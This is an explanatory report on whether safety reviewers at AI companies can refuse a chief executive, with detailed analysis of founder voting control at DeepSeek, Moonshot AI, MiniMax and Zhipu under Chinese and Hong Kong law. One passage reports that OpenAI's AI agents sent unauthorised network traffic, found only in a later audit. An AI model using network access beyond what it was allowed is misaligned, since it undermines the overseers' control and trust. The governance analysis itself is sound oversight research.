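# Founder and conglomerate control as a limit on independent safety review in Asian AI companies

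## What a safety reviewer needs in order to refuse a chief executive

Some AI companies have a person or body whose job is to judge whether a model is safe to train, use or release. This safety reviewer may be an officer, a team of researchers, a committee of directors or a legally separate organisation. The hard case is refusing a model that the chief executive wants to go ahead with. Whether the refusal holds depends a good deal on who controls the company, because whoever controls it can usually replace the reviewer, and often the people the reviewer might appeal to.

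At several Asian AI developers, one person has control. That person may be a founder who runs the company and holds most of the votes, or the head of a conglomerate, a group of legally separate companies (affiliates) under one family or group head. Koreans call such a group a chaebol.

### How authority runs through a company

Shareholders own a company and can elect and remove its directors. The board of directors sets strategy, oversees risk, and appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The chief executive runs the business from day to day and, directly or through other managers, appoints and dismisses everyone else, usually including the safety staff.

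Normally each share carries one vote, and whoever has more than half of the votes cast can fill the board. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to choose most of the directors. That can take less than half of all the votes. For example, if holders of only 60% of the votes take part in an election, 31% is enough to win. Some boards include independent directors, who have no job in the company and no close tie to its management or controlling shareholder, but they still depend on the shareholders' vote for their seats.

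A safety reviewer's reporting line matters more than their job title. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies a scheme that banks and many listed firms already use. Researchers and product managers are responsible for the risks of what they build. Risk, legal and compliance staff support and challenge them. Internal audit, which evaluates whether the company's risk management works, reports directly to the board. The risk staff therefore ultimately work for the chief executive whose plans they challenge, and only the auditors are outside management. The scheme is popular, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk.

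A company usually sets out its commitments on these points in its safety framework, a published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in older high-risk industries. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide to proceed or stop. But seven scored 10% or less for having any function that can challenge management, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. These scores measure published commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice.

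### Four conditions for a refusal to hold

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask of every AI developer who inside it can stop a model, as opposed to recommending a stop or requesting a delay. Their paper is a proposal, and they concede that the theory behind it does not prove that their measures would work. But it agrees on the essentials with earlier work on ethics boards and internal audit, and together these writings support four conditions:

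1. The reviewer has the final decision, or can send the refusal to someone who does.
2. The person whom the reviewer refuses cannot dismiss or replace the reviewer.
3. The reviewer has information, staff and a budget of their own.
4. The reviewer has a route outside the company.

Giving a safety reviewer the final decision is legally difficult. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines the options for a company that wants a standing body to keep its conduct ethical. It concludes that if the members are employees, making the body's decisions legally binding is very difficult and perhaps impossible. If the body is a separate legal entity, a contract can make its decisions binding, but nobody can force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach. The contract may also allow an override, for example by letting the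 directors overrule the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority that it did. In 2023 Schuett, Reuel and Carlier knew of one such body whose decisions were binding, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, not on the release of models. They expected many companies to oppose a body with that much power.

Few reviewers will have the final say, but they can do without it if someone other than the chief executive must decide what happens after a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues sketch a path for this, from a named senior person to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The time limits matter because the board cannot prevent a release if it hears the appeal afterwards. If no such path exists, or if it leads back to the chief executive, the chief executive has an executive override, meaning the power to go ahead despite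 the refusal.

Protection from dismissal is the condition that companies can most easily fake. Schuett and colleagues point out that an internal ethics board exists at the discretion of senior management or the directors, and that its members have little protection if they argue for unwelcome measures. They propose that members be removable only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of a decision, and that the board choose its own later members. Otherwise, a company that can't dismiss anyone can still wait for terms to expire and appoint more agreeable people. Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce the whole matter to who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

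Two failures described in the ethics-board paper show how little a reviewer can do without these protections. Google closed an external advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, amid protest over some of its members. Axon, the American maker of Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Google's case is about bad appointments more than refusals, so it shows only that a company can close such a body at will. Axon's case is more relevant because the board had no chance to refuse the plan, and resigning in public was the strongest move its members had left.

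A safety reviewer also needs reliable information. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors who report directly to the board would narrow this gap in information, but he notes that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* what such auditors would need to see, from organisation charts and internal reports to incident records, model evaluations and system logs. More access improves auditors' judgments but raises the risk of leaks, which gives a reluctant chief executive a respectable reason to withhold information.

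A reviewer with access to information also needs people and time to make sense of it. Engineers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Until then, the company had the evidence but could not have said what to refuse. A reviewer also needs secure funding, because whoever grants a budget each year can cut it after an unwelcome decision. Meta reduces that risk for its Oversight Board, which has an annual budget of $20 million, by paying a trust several years in advance.

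The remaining condition is a route outside the company, which could be as limited as a protected call to a regulator or as strong as an outside body that can halt a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues take bank supervision as their model. A bank cannot choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally to actions such as freezing a product. They caution that the Swiss supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

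None of the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues examined promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings free from interference. Gomez and colleagues explain that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about their risk management. This helps, but whoever elects the board can still influence what happens to a report made to it. OpenAI's arrangement looks more like an outside check. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made the oversight role of its safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that allowed the company to restructure. Because the regulators' consent depends on that role, management cannot quietly abolish it.

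### A failed test twelve days before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. Its safety framework permits release only if skilled testers get working help with a chemical weapon in at most 1 of every 1,000 attempts. On 20 May, the company learns that the rate is 12 in 1,000. The head of safety refuses the release until engineers have strengthened the safeguards and rerun the test, which will take six weeks. The chief executive thinks the testers were unrealistically skilled, and a competitor is about to launch. The framework sends such disagreements to the board, where five of the seven members are independent. The board meets on 22 May and backs the head of safety by four votes to three.

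Suppose instead that the shareholders are dispersed, with the largest holding 6% of the votes and the chief executive 2%. The chief executive can argue the point again or try to unseat the four directors, which requires persuading the holders of most of the votes cast, few of whom have heard of the test. If the company's rules require 21 days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, the attempt cannot succeed before 12 June, and it may well fail. Meanwhile, the directors can dismiss the chief executive. The release is delayed, and the engineers get their six weeks.

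The result was not certain, since the model would have been released on 1 June if one director had changed their mind. Dispersed ownership gives the reviewer a decision-maker who is free to decide either way, but even that freedom has limits unrelated to shareholdings. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, after which he was rehired and the board was reshuffled.

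Suppose the chief executive is instead a founder with 60% of the shareholder votes, while the test result, the seven directors and their four-to-three vote stay the same. The founder doesn't need to persuade anyone. The founder calls a meeting, replaces the four directors on 12 June, and has the new board approve the release that afternoon. The head of safety can be dismissed by evening. The refusal has delayed the release by eleven days. If the law lets a majority holder act by written resolution, without a meeting, the refusal may not delay the release at all.

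It probably would not come to a vote, because the four directors know on 22 May that the founder would win. One or two of them may prefer to keep their seats and bargain for a stronger filter or a smaller first release. The minutes would then show that the board heard the concern and approved the launch. They would not show an override, which makes the founder's power hard to observe from outside.

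The two companies differ only after the board votes. Before then, an outsider comparing their frameworks, safety staff and directors' independence would have found no difference. A larger budget or better data would have made the refusal in the founder's company better informed but would not have saved it. Protection in the head of safety's contract would have helped a little by making dismissal slower or more expensive, but the new board could still have released the model over the objection. If the law had required the company to send the failed test to a regulator with the power to bar the release, the founder could not have used the 60% to override the regulator, and both companies would have waited.

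A founder may be alarmed by the result of a safety review and cancel the launch. But a founder with a majority of the votes accepts the reviewer's refusal by choice and can override the next one.

### What a founder takes out of the chain and a group head puts in

A chief executive ordinarily answers to directors, who answer to someone else. When the chief executive is also the controlling founder, the directors answer to the chief executive. The board still meets and may have independent members, but a safety reviewer who appeals to it against a release is appealing to people the chief executive can remove. Reviewers at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose founders have voting control, are in roughly this position. For them, it matters less than it seems whether the safety framework gives final authority to the board or the chief executive.

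A group head adds a level of authority above the chief executive. An AI unit in a Korean conglomerate may be an affiliate with its own shareholders, directors and chief executive, but other companies that the group head controls may hold the shares that decide elections to its board. The group head may have no seat on that board and no role in the affiliate's safety framework.

Two of the four conditions become harder to meet as a result. A reviewer may persuade the affiliate's chief executive, or even its whole board, without reaching the person who decides, since the decision to launch may have come from above. Rules that stop the affiliate's chief executive from dismissing the reviewer protect against the wrong person if the reviewer has in effect refused the group head. The extra layer of control can also help the reviewer, because a group head who wants caution can overrule an affiliate's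 chief executive who does not. The reviewer would need a way to reach the group head, and a framework written for the affiliate alone does not provide one.

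## How founders of Chinese AI companies keep voting control

Developing large AI models costs far more than most founders can pay, so they need investors, who get votes when they buy ordinary shares. A founder who sells enough of these shares can no longer replace the board at will. Chinese AI companies raised enormous sums from outside investors in 2026, yet the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax all seem to have kept control, each by a different method. At Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, eight shareholders vote as a bloc.

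Ownership figures for these companies are easy to misread because some measure economic interest and others measure voting control. A look-through interest is a person's economic share of a company, counted through every intermediate holding. Someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of a developer has a look-through interest of 24%. Voting control is the share of votes that the person can direct, which in this example may be the firm's whole 40%. The ownership-control gap is the difference between the two, which would then be 16 percentage points.

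### DeepSeek's blocking stake

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, funded it mainly through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and at first refused outside investment. Before April 2026, he held 1% of the operating company in his own name, and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held the other 99%. That month, amid reports of a first funding round, DeepSeek raised its registered capital (the amount shareholders have formally committed) from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liang subscribed for the entire increase, which raised his direct stake to 34% and reduced Cheng'en's to 66%.

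The 34% figure matters because Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to amend a company's articles of association (its constitution), change its capital, merge it or dissolve it. A shareholder with more than one-third can therefore block these changes, as DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* explained. Ordinary decisions, such as electing directors, need more than half of the votes. If a company had written a safety reviewer's protections into its articles, a shareholder with two-thirds of the votes could delete them, and one with just over a third could block their deletion.

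Liang did not need a veto in April because he had all the votes. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* reports that he had a look-through interest of 84.29% and 100% of the votes after the change. Liang and Cheng'en were the only shareholders on the register, so he must also have directed Cheng'en's votes. Subtracting his direct 34% from his look-through interest leaves 50.29 points, which is about 76% of Cheng'en's 66%. Other people own the remaining quarter of the partnership and, on these numbers, have no say in how it votes.

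Liang's direct stake in DeepSeek gave him a veto that he would keep even if he lost control of the partnership. DIGITIMES reported that market observers saw the stake as a standard step before institutional investors arrive. It carried a veto on its own for less than three months, because new capital cut it to about 31% in July, below the one-third needed for a veto, and to 25.6% in November. Since July, Liang's control of DeepSeek has depended on partnerships.

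### Two funding rounds without votes

A holding partnership is a limited partnership that pools investors' money and holds the company's shares. Its limited partners supply nearly all the money and receive nearly all the gains, but its managing partner runs it and votes its shares, and may own almost none of it. The company's register lists the partnership as one shareholder, so the limited partners do not vote at the company's meetings.

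DeepSeek used this structure for its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026 at about 51 billion yuan (over $7 billion). HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權* described the terms, citing the American technology publication The Information. Nearly all outside investors had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They received priority access to financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds, but they had no votes in DeepSeek and could not transfer their holdings for five years. The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which invested about 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek. It received voting rights and was exempt from the five-year restriction on transfers.

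People close to Liang told The Information that the lock-up was meant to select investors who did not want a quick profit. It also stops shareholders without votes from selling, which is their usual remedy. An investor alarmed by a DeepSeek release could complain to Liang or decline to invest again, but could not vote against him or sell before 2031.

These terms come from unnamed people, but public records confirm that money went into DeepSeek through a partnership. On 14 July, DeepSeek registered two new shareholders, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli with 8.52% and the national fund with 0.28%, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). Two days later, Korrun, a listed Chinese company, announced that it had invested through Chengli and held an indirect stake of 0.0114% in DeepSeek. The evidence for the five-year lock-up and the absence of votes comes only from press reports.

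Liang was also the largest investor in the round, putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own money. According to a source in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), this would ensure he still steered the company. That explanation seems incomplete, since he would have directed the partnership's votes no matter who supplied its money. The 20 billion yuan mainly protected his economic share, which fell only from 84.29% to 81.65%.

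The second round was about twice as large and followed the same pattern. It raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, according to media reports collected in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The money went into another partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, whose 31 outside partners include the internet company Tencent, the state-owned operator China Mobile and funds linked to the battery maker CATL. They have no votes in DeepSeek either. Chengyan's managing partner is a small company, Hangzhou Chengce, and Liang owns 99% of it. When the investors came in, Chengce's share of the partnership fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%. It stayed in charge because a managing partner's authority comes from its role, not from how much it has paid in.

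*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that Tencent's vehicle holds 9.5653% of Chengyan, the largest single stake. Chengyan holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, so Tencent's new indirect stake in DeepSeek is about 1.65%. Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for this, on top of 10 billion in June, but it cannot vote, while the national fund can vote with 0.39%.

杨 also found that DeepSeek vetted would-be investors and turned away one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Investors who asked for better terms were told there was nothing to negotiate. They received little information about the company, and at least one state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not allow such a structure. The others accepted the terms because far more people wanted to invest than DeepSeek had room for. A founder with a weaker bargaining position may not get a deal like this, and the position of Chinese AI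 companies weakened in November 2026. The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Z.ai's shares had fallen more than 85% from their June peak and that MiniMax was trading below its issue price.

### How many votes Liang Wenfeng directs

Liang's look-through interest fell from 81.65% to 67.4% with the second round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Dilution alone would produce almost exactly this fall. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, and 81.65% × 16.447 ÷ 19.919 comes to 67.42%. Liang therefore seems to have sold nothing and put no significant sum into this round.

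The same article describes Liang Wenfeng as still controlling more than two-thirds of DeepSeek, but the new figure of 67.4% measures his financial stake. The two-thirds threshold for amending the articles of association applies to votes, so he would not necessarily lose that power if another funding round took his stake below two-thirds. Estimating his votes requires the register as it stood after the change of 17 November, which 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地* (2026) gives in full.

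| Shareholder of DeepSeek, 17 November 2026 | Share of registered capital | Who directs the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en partnership | 49.70% | Liang, judging by the April figures |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan partnership (second round) | 17.27% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| Hangzhou Chengli partnership (first round) | 7.04% | Liang, as its reported manager |
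| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The fund |

If votes follow registered capital, Liang controls about 99.6% of the votes. Between July and November, his economic interest fell by 14 percentage points, while his voting share fell by about 0.1 points. The gap between his voting share and economic interest is now about 32 points, up from 16 in April.

The estimate may not hold if DeepSeek's articles allocate votes in some other proportion, or if a private agreement gives investors a veto over certain decisions. The evidence that Liang controls Cheng'en is a report from April. His direct stake and Cheng'en's add up to 75.3%, so he would still have more than two-thirds of the votes if every outside investor in Chengyan and Chengli gained a vote and used it against him. If he lost Cheng'en but kept everything else, he would have 49.9%, just short of a majority.

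DeepSeek then registered a change of investors and filed new articles of association on 24 November. IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) reported the filing but not its contents. The new articles might change how votes work, so the figures above are those of 17 November. The register also names Pei Tian as DeepSeek's legal representative, the person who formally acts for a Chinese company, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*. Readers who relied on the register alone could underestimate the founder's control, because it shows the founder owning a quarter of the company and someone else acting for it.

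A prospectus should eventually settle much of this, but DeepSeek does not seem to have published one by late November. According to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026), the investment bank CITIC Securities was examining the company in September for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, but the two had not signed the formal agreement that precedes an application. In November The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek might list in 2027.

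The uncertainty about Liang's exact share of the votes hardly matters to a safety reviewer at DeepSeek, because he can choose every director and rewrite the articles of association whether he has 75% or 99.6%. The outside investors, including the national fund, do not now have enough votes between them to stop him.

### Moonshot's majority in Beijing

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, seems to have a simpler structure. Its founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8% of the Beijing operating company in his own name. WireScreen, a firm that traces Chinese corporate filings, reports this figure in *Built and Owned* (2026), based on a register that listed thirteen direct shareholders as of 6 August 2026. Caixin Global gives about the same share in an AI-generated summary of its September profile of Yang.

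If each share of the Beijing company carries one vote, Yang can elect its directors alone. He cannot amend its articles alone, because that takes two-thirds of the votes and he is almost 15 points short. The other twelve shareholders hold 48.2% between them and could block an amendment if enough of them agreed. On paper, his control is much weaker than Liang's. He could replace a board that sided with a safety reviewer, but he would need other shareholders' votes to remove a protection that the articles gave the reviewer.

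However, the important votes may not be in the Beijing company. Most Chinese AI start-ups began with a holding company registered abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, in which the founders and foreign venture investors hold their shares. Contracts often give the holding company control of the Chinese business, even where its name does not appear on the Chinese register. WireScreen cautions that its percentages describe the operating company, not a founder's stake in the wider group. It also reports that Moonshot is considering dismantling its offshore structure before it lists in Hong Kong, which could soon make the 51.8% figure out of date.

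Moonshot's offshore shareholder register, the rights attached to each class of shares and any vetoes that investors negotiated are private. WireScreen found reports of Alibaba's stake ranging from the mid-teens to 36%, none of which Moonshot had confirmed. Yang's stake may change, since investors in his previous start-up, Recurrent AI, have brought arbitration over how he left to found Moonshot. Negotiations over equity continue, according to Caixin Global.

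Moonshot has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, so the public cannot read its draft prospectus. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target, and the newspaper still reported that target in late November. A published prospectus would show whether Yang controls the listed company, and through which shares. Until one is available, the 51.8% figure is good evidence that he controls the company on the Chinese register, but weak evidence about the group as a whole.

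### MiniMax's ten-vote shares

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, has already published information about its founder's control because it listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. The founder, Yan Junjie, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. A safety reviewer who refused a request from him and appealed to the board would be appealing to a board he chairs.

Yan keeps control of MiniMax through weighted voting rights, which give founders' shares more votes each than other shares. According to the chapter *Share Capital* in MiniMax's draft listing document (2025), each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten, and only the founders hold Class B shares. But every share has one vote on a short list of reserved matters, including the removal of independent directors.

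The effect on control follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction *a* of all the shares, that all of the founder's shares carry ten votes, and that everyone else's carry one. For every share in the company, the founder then has 10*a* votes and the others have 1 − *a*. The founder's share of the votes, *v*, is

v = 10a / (10a + 1 − a) = 10a / (1 + 9a).

A founder with one-eleventh of the equity, about 9.1%, gets exactly half of the votes. WireScreen puts the equity share of Yan's holding vehicles at 22.7% after a share placement in July 2026. At that share, the formula gives 2.27 ÷ 3.043, or about 74.6% of the votes.

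The reported figure is 72.1%, as of the listing in January. The formula gives a higher figure because Yan's company does not fit its assumptions, as the share counts in the draft document show. Adjusting for the date would widen the gap, because Yan presumably held a larger share of the equity in January, before the placement, and the formula would then give him more than 74.6%.

Before the listing added new shares, MiniMax was to have 280.1 million shares. Yan had 74.1 million ten-vote shares and an interest in 3.4 million one-vote shares, together 27.7% of the equity. The formula gives him 79.3% of the votes for that stake, but adding up the actual votes gives him 744 million out of 1,010 million, or 73.7%. Nearly five percentage points of the difference arise because his co-founder Ms Yun, the chief operating officer, had 7 million ten-vote shares of her own, which add 70 million votes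 to the total. The rest arises because Yan's one-vote shares carry fewer votes than the formula assumes. The company then sold new one-vote shares in the listing, which would bring his share of the votes down towards the reported 72.1%.

By the same counts, an equity share of 22.7% after July corresponds to roughly 69.5% of the votes, if neither founder has converted or sold any ten-vote shares since the draft. MiniMax also issued convertible securities in July, and converting them into shares would lower the voting figure further. The decline is slow, however, as Yan has lost about five points of equity and about four points of the vote since the draft.

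Unlike Liang's partnerships, weighted voting rights belong to a particular person in a particular position under published rules, which could matter to a safety reviewer. *Share Capital* explains that a founder's extra votes end if the founder dies, leaves the board, or, in the stock exchange's view, becomes incapable of serving as a director. They also end, with limited exceptions, if the founder transfers the shares or control of their votes to someone else. Yan and Ms Yun must undertake to follow these rules, and any shareholder can enforce that undertaking in court. If Yan left the board, his share of the votes would fall from about 70% to roughly his share of the equity. He is unlikely to be forced out, though, because his own votes largely decide who sits on the board.

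### Zhipu's eight allied shareholders

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department and listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax. Eight shareholders control it by acting in concert, which means they have agreed to vote together. WireScreen, citing the prospectus, reports that they hold 30.2% of the company between them. If each of their shares carries one vote, their share of the votes equals their share of the company.

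The eight hold 30.2% of the shares, so their power depends on how many other shareholders vote. They could elect directors without help only if holders of less than 60.4% of the shares took part, because 30.2% would then be more than half of the votes cast. Amending the articles of a listed Chinese company requires a special resolution, which needs two-thirds of the votes at the meeting. The eight could therefore block an amendment if turnout stayed below about 90%, as it usually does at listed companies. They are likely to have more influence in a routine election than in a contested vote that draws large outside investors.

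Some agreements to act in concert name one person whose view prevails when members disagree, while others require a vote within the group or expire after a few years. Zhipu's terms matter because a bloc directed by one founder is effectively a controlling shareholder, whereas a bloc that has to agree internally gives a safety reviewer eight people to persuade. WireScreen attributes control to a "founder group" without identifying a leader. Of the four companies, Zhipu is the one where a board could most plausibly uphold a refusal and keep its seats, if only because replacing the board would take more votes than the eight have.

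### The four companies compared

MiniMax has the widest ownership-control gap, about 47 points, yet Yan's control is weaker than Liang's, whose gap is about 32. A founder who owns most of a company and directs nearly all of its votes has a smaller gap than one who owns a fifth and directs two-thirds. The gap is better understood as a measure of how far a founder's power exceeds what the founder stands to lose if a decision damages the company. The votes column is the better guide to who can replace a board.

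| Company and controller | Device | Economic share | Votes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng | Direct stake and Cheng'en partnership | 84.29% | 100% | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng | First investors' partnership added | 81.65% | About 99.7% (estimate) | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng | Second investors' partnership added | 67.4% | About 99.6% (estimate) | 17 November 2026 |
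| Moonshot AI, Yang Zhilin | Majority of the Beijing company | 51.8% of that company; group share not public | 51.8% of that company if one vote per share; group votes not public | August 2026 |
| MiniMax, Yan Junjie | Weighted voting rights | 27.7% before new shares (calculated) | 73.7% (calculated) | 2025 draft |
| MiniMax, Yan Junjie | Weighted voting rights | Not given | 72.1% | January 2026 |
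| MiniMax, Yan Junjie | Weighted voting rights | 22.7% | About 69.5% (estimate) | After July 2026 placement |
| Zhipu, eight shareholders | Acting in concert | 30.2% | 30.2% if one vote per share | January 2026 |

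## What a controlling founder can do to a safety reviewer under company law and listing rules

Shareholders do not normally vote on whether to dismiss a head of safety. A controlling founder has to exercise power over safety staff through the board and then management, and the law on each step can slow the founder down. For a Chinese company, most of these rules are in the revised *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which took effect in July 2024.

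### From a shareholder vote to a dismissal

The law distinguishes limited liability companies, the usual form for a private business, from joint-stock companies, the form a listed company must take. DeepSeek and Moonshot's Beijing company appear from their names to be limited liability companies. Removing a director of a limited liability company takes more than half of all votes, including those of shareholders who stay away. Liang Wenfeng has far more than that at DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin's 51.8% is just enough at Moonshot's Beijing company if votes there are proportional to capital, as they are unless the articles of association set a different rule.

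A director's removal takes effect on the day of the resolution. A director removed mid-term without a justifiable reason can claim compensation, so directors removed for backing a safety reviewer against the founder may be entitled to money but not reinstatement.

The founder of a limited liability company must give 15 days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, unless the articles or all the shareholders set a different period. In the first section's example of a failed chemical-weapons test, the board backed the head of safety on 22 May and the founder needed 21 days to replace the directors. With 15 days' notice, the founder could replace them on 6 June, and the refusal would delay the release by five days instead of eleven. A hostile board could lengthen the delay by declining to call the meeting. The company's supervisors may then call it, and if they decline too, any holder of a tenth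 of the votes may.

Shareholders of a limited liability company can make decisions without a meeting only if they all agree in writing. Until July 2026, DeepSeek had two shareholders, Liang and a partnership that he apparently directed, so he could in effect have replaced the board on his signature alone. The National AI Industry Investment Fund then became a shareholder. Its 0.39% stake is too small to outvote Liang, but without its consent he has to call a meeting and wait out the notice period.

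The new board can then replace the manager, the law's term for the person who runs the business. Each director has one vote, and a decision needs votes from more than half of all the directors. A director may also serve as manager, so a founder can hold both posts.

The law has far fewer rules about safety staff. The board hires and dismisses deputy managers and the head of finance on the manager's nomination, and it decides which internal departments exist. The manager otherwise has whatever powers the articles or the board grant. Only the board could therefore dismiss a head of safety who ranks as a deputy manager, but the manager alone could probably dismiss one of lower rank. Closing the whole safety department arguably requires a board decision. These rules offer little protection once the founder has chosen the board, and no provision guarantees a safety team a budget.

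### Supervisors and controllers without a title

Chinese companies traditionally have a separate board of supervisors that oversees the directors and managers. It has protections and powers that a safety reviewer would want. Directors and senior executives cannot sit on it, and employees elect at least a third of its members. It can demand reports from executives, question directors at board meetings, investigate anything abnormal and hire an accounting firm at the company's expense.

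The supervisory board cannot stop a decision. It can tell directors or executives to correct actions that damage the company's interests, and if they break the law or the articles, it can propose to the shareholders that they be removed. At a company with a controlling founder, the board would be asking the founder to remove the founder's own appointees.

The revised law lets a company replace its supervisors with an audit committee made up of directors. In a joint-stock company, the committee must have at least three members, most of whom hold no other post in the company and have no relationship that could affect their judgment. The law sets no such test for a limited liability company, but Mondaq's legal commentary *Analysis of the Struggle for Control of Chinese Companies* argues that directors who run the business should not sit on its committee either, since they could not have been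 supervisors. A small limited liability company can have a single supervisor, or none if every shareholder agrees.

A limited liability or joint-stock company with 300 or more employees must have an employee-elected director, unless it has a board of supervisors with employee members. A founder's votes do not decide who fills that seat, but the director has only one vote on the board and still works for the chief executive.

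The law lets a company's articles give supervisors further powers, so a company could create a stronger safety reviewer by giving them a say over releases. But shareholders with two-thirds of the votes could delete the clause, and at DeepSeek, Liang controls enough votes to do so.

The revised law also imposes a director's duties of loyalty and diligence on a controller who is not a director but in fact runs the company's affairs. If a controller instructs a director or senior executive to do something that damages the company or its shareholders, the two are jointly liable. A founder therefore cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the board and giving orders from outside it.

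These duties protect the company and its shareholders. An unsafe release that harms strangers breaches them only if it also harms the company, for instance through fines or lawsuits, and they are enforced only if someone sues. In a limited liability company, any shareholder can sue on the company's behalf after asking its supervisors or board to do so. In a joint-stock company, the shareholder must have held at least 1% of the shares, alone or with others, for 180 days. The national fund, the only registered shareholder of DeepSeek outside Liang's reach, holds 0.39%. It could sue today, but not on its own if DeepSeek became a joint-stock company in order to list. The investors in Liang's partnerships are not shareholders of DeepSeek, so they could not sue on its behalf before or after such a change, and they lack a registered shareholder's right to consult its board resolutions.

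### Private, Shanghai-listed and Hong Kong-listed companies

Listing brings independent directors and more disclosure, but it does little to limit a founder whose power rests on ordinary shares. The table compares a private Chinese company with one listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, where DeepSeek is preparing to list, and with MiniMax, a Cayman Islands company listed in Hong Kong.

| | Private limited liability company | Company listed on the STAR Market | MiniMax in Hong Kong |
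|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to remove an ordinary director | More than half of all votes | More than half of the votes at the meeting | More than half of the votes at the meeting, with ten votes for each founder share |
| Extra votes for founders | Whatever the articles allow | Only on shares issued before listing, and not when choosing supervisors or audit committee members | Ten per share, except on reserved matters |
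| Independent directors | Not required | Required | At least three, and at least a third of the board |
| Time needed to call a vote | 15 days' notice unless the articles differ | 15 days' notice for an interim meeting | Up to 42 days after a shareholder's request if the directors use all their time |

Hong Kong limits weighted voting rights through its reserved matters, on which every share carries one vote. *Share Capital* lists five for MiniMax:

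- amending the company's constitution;
- changing the rights attached to a class of shares;
- appointing, electing or removing an independent director;
- appointing or removing the auditors;
- voluntarily winding up the company.

An independent director who backs a safety reviewer's refusal has some protection from the founder's extra votes, which could help the reviewer. If MiniMax adopted a safety clause in its constitution, the clause would have some protection too. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, could not use the extra votes on his ten-vote shares to delete it, whereas Liang could delete such a clause at DeepSeek.

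The reserved matters do not cover model releases, the choice of chief executive, the safety budget or the removal of non-independent directors. They also do not limit a founder who holds most of the ordinary shares. If DeepSeek listed with its partnerships intact and sold new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, Liang would still control about 90% of the votes at one vote per share. Zhipu, which is also listed in Hong Kong, has no known weighted voting rights, so the eight shareholders who vote together there have 30.2% of the votes on every question.

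### Removing an independent director at MiniMax

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives shareholdings as of April 2026, so the same vote can be counted in two ways. The company had 232,532,774 ordinary shares with one vote each and 81,102,534 founder shares with ten votes each. Yan controlled 5,000,000 of the ordinary shares and 74,102,534 of the founder shares. The example here is a hypothetical attempt by Yan to remove an independent director who has backed a refusal, assuming that a simple majority of the votes cast is enough and that every share votes.

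| April 2026 | Founder shares carry ten votes | Every share carries one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 1,043,558,114 | 313,635,308 |
| Yan's votes | 746,025,340 | 79,102,534 |
| Yan's share | 71.49% | 25.22% |
| Further votes he needs | None | About 77.7 million |

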